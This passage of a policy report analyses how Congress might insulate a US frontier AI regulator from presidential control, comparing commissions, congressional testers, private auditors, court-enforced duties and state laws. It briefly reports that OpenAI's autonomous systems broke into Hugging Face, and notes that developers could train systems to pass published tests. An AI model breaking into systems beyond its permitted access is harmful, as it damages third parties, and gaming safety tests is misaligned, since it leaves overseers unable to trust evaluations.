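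Other proposals would also keep the work inside the Commerce Department. H.R. 9363, a bill before the House Science Committee, would write an AI centre into law, with the Commerce Secretary acting through an Under Secretary. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed in October that NIST set safety standards and that government and outside experts test systems continuously. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it from January because Democrats won the Senate in November.

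The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September. The bill will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

### The case for insulation

Supporters of insulation want AI policy to last longer than one presidency. Developers plan data centres and new systems years ahead, but federal policy changed direction within four months in 2026. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier systems before their release. In September he endorsed what he called "self-policing", which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a move in the opposite direction. A developer that expects the next President to drop a safety rule has less reason to spend money complying with it, and may do better to wait until the election.

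However, insulation preserves bad policies as well as good ones. More efficient training could make systems below the 10²⁶ threshold just as dangerous as today's largest ones, and a protected commission might defend an outdated threshold for years. The FRONTIER Act worsens this problem by letting the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. Congress can also make a duty last by writing it into a statute, without protecting any official. This works well for a specific duty, such as reporting an incident within a deadline. It works less well for inspections, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's leaders closed most of its ongoing examinations in 2025 and 2026 without breaking any statutory minimum.

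Another argument for insulation is that testers may have to report findings their superiors do not want to hear. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Suppose CAISSI found, a month before the release of the best American system, that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Publishing the finding might delay the release and help a Chinese competitor. An acting director who could be fired at any time would have a strong incentive to ask for more tests or to send the result privately to the White House.

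Some people argue that being closer to the White House might bring CAISSI more attention and money, and it does need money. The FRONTIER Act's largest category covers developers that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an average of $3.3 billion a year, more than 300 times CAISSI's budget. With $10 million, even a director protected from removal could miss a dangerous capability for lack of staff and computing power. But extra money from the White House would not solve the problem of unwelcome findings, and might make it worse if the centre came to depend on the President's approval.

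Insulation could also stop a President from using safety rules to reward or punish particular companies. There are few frontier developers, so almost any decision gives some an advantage over others. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, still advises Trump on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Nvidia also signed the accord. This does not show that anyone has received favours, but a rival that lost a decision would have reason to question whether it was fair.

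Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could do serious damage before a court ruled on it. If a developer earned $50 million a day from a system, a full 45-day suspension would cost it $2.25 billion in revenue, and some customers would not return. The Secretary could issue the order before completing a technical assessment, and without warning if he thought the danger was too imminent to give any. Justice Gorsuch's worry in *Slaughter* about a President turning several agencies against one company applies especially to this power.

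Opponents of insulation can answer that procedure protects companies better than independence does, since a hostile majority on a commission could also single out a company. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for an order, state what the developer must do to have it lifted and defend it at a hearing. This is a good answer when the government punishes a company, which can then go to court, but not when the government favours a company by leaving it alone. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but under the bill he only "may" issue an order. Insulation matters most in that situation, because the people at risk may never learn that there was a decision to challenge.

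### The case against insulation

The *Slaughter* majority treated the President's accountability to voters as a constitutional requirement, and there is also a practical argument for it. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors would judge whether a system's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Tests can help estimate how likely a system is to assist in an attack, but they cannot show how much risk people should accept in exchange for faster medical research. Voters can replace a President who makes that choice badly but cannot remove a commissioner with six years left to serve.

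The argument from electoral accountability is weaker for rare disasters than for ordinary regulation. Voters notice a high price or a long wait for a licence, but they do not see a catastrophe that a regulator prevented, and they cannot judge test results that the government keeps secret. They can punish a President after a disaster, when it is too late to prevent it. Voters also gain nothing if a President can suppress or soften a test result. Electoral accountability is therefore a good reason for the President to control how much risk the country accepts, but not what the testers report.

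Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has called advanced AI "a national security issue" and rejected a pause in its development. A decision to stop a leading American developer might depend on classified intelligence about China's progress, or on whether the armed forces needed the system. The President is responsible for defence and foreign policy, and a commission that overruled him could interfere with both.

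National security is the best argument against letting an insulated body halt training, although its supporters sometimes overstate it. The FRONTIER Act already excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so Congress can leave military uses to the President while regulating commercial ones. Almost any rule that slows an American developer could be called a national security matter. If that were enough to require presidential control, the President would also have to control routine audits and incident reports, which rarely depend on secret intelligence.

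A single official can also act faster than a commission in an emergency. In July OpenAI's autonomous systems broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. If a similar attack were hitting hospitals, a Secretary could order the developer to shut the system down that afternoon, whereas five commissioners would have to meet and vote. They might also lack a quorum, as the National Labor Relations Board did in 2025, or split evenly, as the FTC did in 2026.

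Congress could solve most of this problem by letting one commissioner issue a short-term emergency order that would expire unless a majority confirmed it. Speed also helps only if the person in charge wants to act. A Secretary with the power to stop a system within an hour could still ignore a warning, whereas commissioners who disagreed with a decision to ignore it could at least publish their reasons.

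The last objection is that a regulator insulated from the President may come to serve developers or Congress instead. Developers know more about their systems than any agency does, and they can hire away its best staff. Congressional committees can pressure an agency through hearings and funding, and Chief Justice Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that agencies insulated from the President tend to depend more on Congress. The bank regulators whom Elizabeth Warren criticised had independent funding and still neglected borrowers before 2008.

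Large companies may even want regulation if it keeps competitors out. A top OpenAI executive has endorsed independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company may think audits make AI safer, but smaller developers would find them harder to afford if only a few organisations were licensed to do them. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring continuous assessments only from the very largest developers and by having GAO report annually on whether there are enough assessors.

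Presidential control does not remove the risk of capture, however, since companies can lobby the White House too. A developer needs to persuade only the President or his close advisers, but would have to win over a majority of a commission whose members came from different backgrounds and parties. Conflict-of-interest rules, public test results and good salaries would reduce the industry's influence under either arrangement. A regulator insulated from the President should still have these protections.

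### Does formal independence change what regulators do?

Much of this debate assumes that legal protection changes how officials behave. The best-known evidence comes from central banks. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that developed countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation from 1955 to 1988, without slower growth or higher unemployment.

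The comparison cannot prove that independence caused the difference. A country whose voters strongly dislike inflation may both give its central bank independence and elect governments that keep prices stable. In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored central bank laws in dozens of countries and found that stronger legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the bank's governor changed predicted inflation better. Their result suggests that legal protection does little where governments are willing to get around it.

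Research on American regulators gives reason to doubt that independence ever shielded agencies from presidential influence. In a 1991 study, the political scientists Dan Wood and Richard Waterman examined whether the output of seven federal agencies, such as inspections and enforcement actions, changed after new appointments, budget cuts and other political interventions in the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven agencies responded, including independent commissions, and appointments had the largest effect. Since *Humphrey's Executor* was still good law, this shows how much influence a President could have over protected agencies just by choosing who filled their vacancies.

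The study does not show that removal protection was useless, because it has no data on how the same commissions would have behaved without it. The Bureau offers a rough before-and-after comparison. After *Seila Law* ended the Director's protection, the Bureau remained active under President Biden, and it almost stopped bringing new enforcement cases only after Trump replaced its leadership in 2025. The fall in cases therefore shows the effect of a new President who could choose the agency's head, and cannot isolate the effect of losing the protection.

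These findings apply better to an AI regulator's routine work than to its rarest decisions. Researchers could count the regulator's tests, published findings and penalties, and see whether they changed after an election. Orders to halt a frontier system would probably be too rare to study this way. Central banks also have a public measure of success in the inflation rate, while years without an AI catastrophe could reflect either good regulation or luck.

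## Which designs for a frontier AI regulator remain open to Congress?

Congress can still limit a President's control over AI regulation without protecting any official from dismissal. It can give a commission strict voting rules, separate the people who test AI systems from those who enforce the law, require supervision of private auditors, write duties that courts can enforce, or let state regulators act. All five designs are better at keeping information public and rules in force than at making a reluctant government stop a dangerous system.

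### A commission with strict voting rules

After *Slaughter* the President can very probably fire the members of an AI commission, but Congress still decides how many members must be in office and how many must agree before the commission acts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for agencies. It suggests two that would limit a President's influence: a quorum rule, and a supermajority rule requiring support from at least one member outside the President's party.

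Suppose an AI commission has five seats and no party may hold more than three. Under an ordinary rule, three members form a quorum and a majority of those voting decides. Under a strict rule, four members must be in office and any decision needs four votes.

| Members in office | Ordinary rule | Strict rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three from the President's party, two from the other | The President's three can act alone | The President's three need one more vote |
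| Three from the President's party, one from the other | The President's three can act alone | The President's three need the other member's vote |
| Three from the President's party, none from the other | The President's three can act alone | Nobody can act |
| Two from the President's party, none from the other | Nobody can act | Nobody can act |

Under the strict rule, the President can paralyse the commission by firing the two members from the other party, but he can't make it adopt his policies that way. To do that, he needs a fourth vote from outside his party, and the Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee it distrusts. He might still find an independent, or a member of the other party, who shares his views on AI.

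Congress would have to set the threshold as a fixed number of votes. If the statute instead required two-thirds of the members in office, a full commission of five would need four votes. If the President then fired two members, the remaining three would need only two votes, which would remove the protection.

A President who opposes regulation may want a commission that cannot act. If developers may release a system unless the commission forbids it, he can free them from new orders by firing two commissioners, much as Trump stopped the National Labor Relations Board from deciding cases by firing one member. Existing AI rules would stay in force, but the commission could not respond to a new system or impose a penalty that needed a vote.

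Congress could reverse the President's incentive to empty the commission's seats by forbidding the release of a covered system until the commission approved it. A President who wanted rapid releases would then need to keep at least four commissioners in office, including one from outside his party. But the Senate could block all such releases by confirming nobody, and two commissioners could do the same by always voting no. Congress could add a clause approving any system the commission had not considered within 90 days, but that would restore the President's incentive to empty the seats.

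The strict rule carries some legal risk. According to the Supreme Court's official summary of *Slaughter*, neither Congress nor the courts may force the President to keep subordinates he cannot work with. He could argue that a party limit combined with a four-vote rule does this indirectly, because he must either tolerate an opponent on the commission or lose the use of its powers. Congress has a good answer for the voting rule, since the commission's only powers come from the statute, which grants them only when four members agree. The party limit is easier to challenge because it restricts whom the President may choose.

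The strict rule would also make a commission even slower in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

### Separating the testers from the enforcer

Congress could also divide a regulator's work between two bodies. A body in the legislative branch would test frontier systems and publish the results, while a body in the executive branch would issue orders, impose penalties and sue. The President could fire the head of the executive body but not the testers, who would work for Congress, as GAO's auditors do.

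The National Transportation Safety Board can influence policy without giving orders. It investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, and the Transportation Secretary must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. But the board is not part of Congress, and Trump fired one of its members, Alvin Brown, in 2025. The head of an AI testing body would be safer from dismissal if Congress chose them.

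Reports from testers controlled by Congress could not bind the executive. If the statute banned the release of any system the testers judged unsafe, they would be deciding how the law applied to a company, which is close to what the Supreme Court rejected in *Bowsher*. Congress could instead require the enforcer, within ten days of an adverse report, to issue an order or publish its reasons for not doing so.

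A developer might release the system during those ten days, so Congress would also need a waiting period. Merger law already requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. If an AI statute imposed a 40-day wait from the day a developer submitted its system, the testers would have 30 days and the enforcer ten. The wait would start automatically, so a President could not prevent it by firing an official.

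Getting access to the systems may be harder than protecting the testers. The Fifth Circuit described searching for evidence and launching investigations as executive work in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026). The case concerned a private body that enforced horse-racing law, not one that informed legislators, but a developer could still cite it if the testers demanded its model. Congressional committees could issue the subpoenas themselves. Congress could also require developers to submit their systems and have the executive penalise those that refused, though a President could then protect a favoured developer by not penalising it.

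This design prevents a President from replacing the testers or editing most of what they publish. He could still hinder them by classifying sensitive findings or withholding intelligence they needed, and he could let the enforcer answer every warning with a weak excuse. The testers' funding would also need protection, or Congress could defund them as it did the Office of Technology Assessment.

Congress might prefer to keep the testers inside an executive agency, where they would have easier access to classified information. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can require Senate consent for inferior officers as well as agency heads. If Congress required it for the chief examiner, the Senate could reject an unqualified nominee. But the *Perkins* decision, which supports removal protection for inferior officers, concerned an officer appointed by a department head. An examiner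 appointed by the President with the Senate's consent would fit that precedent less well, so Congress might have to choose between requiring Senate consent and having a stronger legal basis for protecting the examiner from removal.

### Private auditors and self-regulators

A President cannot fire the staff of a private company, so Congress could ask private experts to inspect AI systems. It already uses private regulators in other industries. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private corporation, disciplines brokers under SEC supervision. In 2020 Congress put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under FTC supervision.

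An AI regulator might copy several features of the Horseracing Authority. According to the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), five of the Authority's nine directors must come from outside the horse industry, and industry fees fund its work. A separate committee with members from business, sport and academia chose the first directors. A similar AI body could pay engineers well and keep developers in a minority on its board.

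But Congress cannot give a private body final authority. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, such a body may use government power only if it is subordinate to a federal agency. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set wages for their competitors. Congress then passed a new version in which a federal commission could approve, reject or change the producers' proposals, and the Court upheld it in 1940.

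Congress made a similar correction to the Horseracing Authority. At first the FTC had to approve any Authority rule that was consistent with the statute, even if the commissioners disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the Authority's policy choice. The Fifth Circuit struck down the arrangement in 2022. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to cancel, add to or change the rules, and both appeals courts now accept that part of the scheme.

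The appeals courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate people, search their property, fine them and sue them. The Sixth Circuit upheld these powers in December 2025, mainly because the FTC can review every penalty from scratch and reverse it. The challengers had attacked the whole enforcement system, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. The judges thought it plainly could, for example when video showed a jockey using his whip too much and the FTC reviewed the penalty before it took effect.

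Six months later the Fifth Circuit held the Authority's enforcement powers invalid, because it could do almost everything before the FTC became involved. In one case its investigators searched a vet's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that had become illegal two weeks earlier. The Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months, although he had bought the substance when it was legal and had not tried to use it. The FTC refused to review the decision. Penalties also take effect immediately unless the FTC or an administrative judge suspends them, and the FTC has no role when the Authority sues for an injunction.

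The Sixth Circuit's reasoning works for fines, which the FTC can cancel, but less well for searches and lawsuits, which later review cannot undo. The Sixth Circuit answered that the FTC could control the Authority's enforcement by rule, but the Fifth Circuit replied that an agency cannot use a rule to take away powers that the statute gives to someone else. An AI statute could avoid the dispute by requiring a federal agency to approve each search, penalty or lawsuit in advance.

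The dispute may soon reach the Supreme Court. Thornton (2026), in *Anti-HISA Lawsuit By Three States Asks For Yet Another Go*, reported that Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana had asked the Court to hear their case. The Court docketed their petition on 2 June, nine days before the Fifth Circuit ruled. FBT Gibbons, in *Off to the Races* (2026), expected the conflict to return to the Court. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reported that the racing law was still in effect that month and that a third appeals court had yet to rule again.

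FINRA is a safer model because the SEC has more control over it. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, enforce FINRA's rules, remove its directors for cause and withdraw its status as a regulator. Only the SEC can bring civil suits. The Fifth Circuit relied on these differences, though it took no position on whether FINRA is lawful.

Even FINRA has had to give up some power. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. unanimously stopped it from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA had tried to expel the firm through a fast procedure after finding that it had broken an earlier order more than 35,000 times. The judges split two to one over FINRA's wider authority, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) reports, and did not decide whether its officers needed a government appointment.

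FINRA then changed its rules to require SEC review first. After the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025, Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement* described FINRA's structure as intact. A district judge later dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit. The judge found that FINRA is private and, in the words of AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, subordinate to the SEC "at every turn".

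The supervision that makes a private regulator lawful also reduces its independence by giving the President influence over it. On 26 June 2026 the FTC's two remaining commissioners signed the *Order Reaffirming the Commission's Prior Order Approving the Assessment Methodology Rule Modification* (2026), which concerned how the Horseracing Authority charges its fees. Officials whom the President could replace therefore had a say even over the private body's income.

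Some insulation remains, because the President could not fire the engineer running a test and the agency would have to justify any rule change with reasons a court could review. But that insulation depends on the body being genuinely private. The Fifth Circuit agreed with a trial judge that the Horseracing Authority's directors did not need a government appointment. The trial judge had stressed that the government neither created the Authority nor chose its directors. If Congress let the President appoint an AI auditor's board, the board would look much more like a federal agency, and *Slaughter* could apply to it.

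Private auditors are legally safest when they only advise the agency, as did the private company whose role the Supreme Court approved in *Consumers' Research*. But that company was "just doing arithmetic", whereas an AI auditor would have to judge how dangerous a system was. An agency without its own experts could do little more than accept that judgment, so the government would still have to pay to build its own technical expertise.

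### Duties that courts can enforce

Congress could also write duties into the statute and let courts enforce them. It might require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and require the Commerce Department to publish each report within 30 days. The President cannot fire a federal judge or order a private plaintiff to drop a case, and Congress would not need to fund a new agency.

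The main obstacle is standing, the rule that people may sue in federal court only over a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses could seek damages over the false label. The Court added that letting uninjured people sue would intrude on the President's power to enforce the law.

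Someone injured in a cyberattack could probably sue a developer whose system helped carry it out, but someone who only feared an untested system probably could not. Private lawsuits would therefore usually start after the harm that a regulator should have prevented. Developers could challenge a strict rule in court more easily than citizens could challenge a weak one. The Fifth Circuit let racehorse owners challenge the Authority's powers before it penalised them, because a person subject to a regulation can ordinarily show an injury easily.

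Congress can partly get around this by giving people a right to information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over political spending data that they believed a statute required an organisation to disclose. A hospital that needed an AI test report to protect its computers would have a similar claim if an official withheld it. In *TransUnion*, the Court stressed that missing information must have some harmful effect, so curiosity alone would not be enough.

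Congress could also rely on rewards for whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered, and the Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that such a person has standing. A developer that lied about safety to win a federal contract could face such a suit. But the government can take over the suit, veto a settlement or have the case dismissed, and a President could use these powers to protect a favoured company. Congress could not safely remove them, because the Fifth Circuit treated this control as the main difference between these suits and those brought by the Horseracing Authority.

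Lawsuits can force officials to act only when the law gives them a specific duty. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges may order an agency to take a particular action the law requires, but may not supervise how well it pursues a broad goal. A court could therefore order the Commerce Department to publish an overdue test report. It would be much less likely to order the department to halt an AI system, because since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court has treated decisions not to enforce a law as generally beyond review. Even a successful lawsuit might not finish until the system it concerned was off the market.

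Congress could also authorise state attorneys general to enforce the federal duties, as the FRONTIER Act would. States have more money than most private plaintiffs and sometimes find it easier to establish standing, as in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where Massachusetts challenged the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. A state would therefore do better to sue a developer for breaking the law than to sue the government for not enforcing it.

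*Slaughter* gives developers a new argument against suits by state attorneys general to enforce a federal AI statute. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make local police carry out background checks on gun buyers, partly because the police would be carrying out federal law without meaningful presidential control. A developer could make the same objection to enforcement by a state attorney general. The states could reasonably reply that they would be volunteering and that Congress has long let them enforce federal consumer law in court. Congress could strengthen their position by letting the Justice Department intervene, but this would return some control to the President.

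### Why precise standards now matter twice

Before *Slaughter*, Congress could give a commission a vague instruction and rely on its independence to prevent abuse. Now the same instruction gives the President discretion over how to carry it out, and exposes the statute to the delegation challenges that Justice Gorsuch favours. Congress can reduce both risks by wording the statute precisely.

If Congress told an agency to "prevent unreasonable risks from advanced AI", an agency head who opposed regulation could decide that no current system posed an unreasonable risk. A later head could halt a system because its developer had criticised the President, then find a risk to justify the decision.

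A more precise statute could cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, name the dangerous abilities to test for, and forbid release if a system helped untrained people complete a listed weapons task at more than a stated rate. It could give the agency ten days after a failed test to issue an order. An agency head would then have much less room to excuse a friendly developer or invent a problem with a rival's system. The agency could also show a court the exact words that authorised its order.

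The wording would help plaintiffs too, because judges can enforce a ten-day deadline more easily than a duty to prevent unreasonable risks. It would also make the law harder to reinterpret. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. If the Attorney General claimed that a failed test did not count, a judge could reject that reading.

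Tests and computing thresholds written precisely into a statute go out of date quickly, and Congress amends statutes slowly. Developers could also train a system to pass a test whose details were public. Congress might let the agency add new tests but require it to publish evidence that an old test no longer worked before dropping it. A hostile agency could still refuse to add tests, but it would have more difficulty weakening the original rules.

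### State regulators

The President has less control over state officials than over any federal body. When a state attorney general enforces state law, she uses her state's executive power, so *Slaughter* does not apply to her. The President cannot fire her, choose her cases or cut her salary.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the most far-reaching of the state laws, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It followed laws in California and New York but went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also requires them to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

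Starting in 2028, the audit duty applies to frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and far less for the largest companies. A developer that expected to earn billions from a release might accept the fine.

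The audits also have a narrow purpose. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that developers must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and that the auditor checks whether they have followed them. A company with a weak plan could pass by following it. The audit is more useful against a company that makes strong promises and quietly breaks them, perhaps because a competitor is about to release a better system.

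State laws can still affect the whole country, because a developer would find it awkward to run different safety programmes for the same system in different states. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state laws, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three laws similar enough to set a national standard in practice. The second view fits these laws better for now, but it would no longer hold if other states adopted conflicting rules.

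Congress is the main threat to state regulation, because a federal statute can preempt, or override, state law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but his order could not override those laws by itself. Congress had declined to override them that July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Developers could also argue that one state may not regulate an industry based mostly in another. That argument weakened in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California animal-welfare law that mainly affected pig farmers in other states.

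A new federal regulator could weaken state regulation. The Horseracing Authority's rules override state law, although 38 states had regulated the sport before 2020. If an AI statute let federal rules replace state rules on the same subject, a President who opposed regulation could have the agency adopt a reporting rule with almost no content, which would displace the Illinois requirements. Congress could prevent this by making the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed, although developers would then have to deal with more regulators.

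State regulators also have limits that Congress cannot easily remove. They have no regular access to federal intelligence, and few could afford to test the most advanced systems themselves. A governor who wants to attract data centres may be as reluctant to enforce the law as a President would be.

### The designs compared

The ratings below describe how well each design resists pressure from the federal government, and assume that Congress drafts it carefully.

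| Design | Dismissal | Defunding | Inaction | Political direction | Court challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission with strict voting rules | Weak: firing members can paralyse it | Good only with standing funding | Weak, unless release needs approval | Fair: a decision needs an outside vote | Good for voting rules, less certain for party limits |
| Testers in Congress, enforcer in the executive | Good for testers, weak for the enforcer | Weak if testers need a yearly vote | Fair: warnings are public, but the enforcer can ignore them | Good for testers, weak for the enforcer | Good if reports do not bind anyone |
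| Supervised private auditors | Good for auditors, weak for the supervising agency | Good with industry fees, but the agency may control them | Fair: audits continue, but penalties need the agency | Fair: the agency can change the rules | Good for advice, uncertain for enforcement |
| Statutory duties enforced in court | Good: plaintiffs do not depend on an official | Good: plaintiffs pay for their own cases | Fair for specific duties, but slow | Good if the wording is precise | Fair: standing excludes many plaintiffs |
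| State regulators | Good: the President cannot fire them | Good: states pay for them | Varies by state | Good | Fair, but Congress can override state law |
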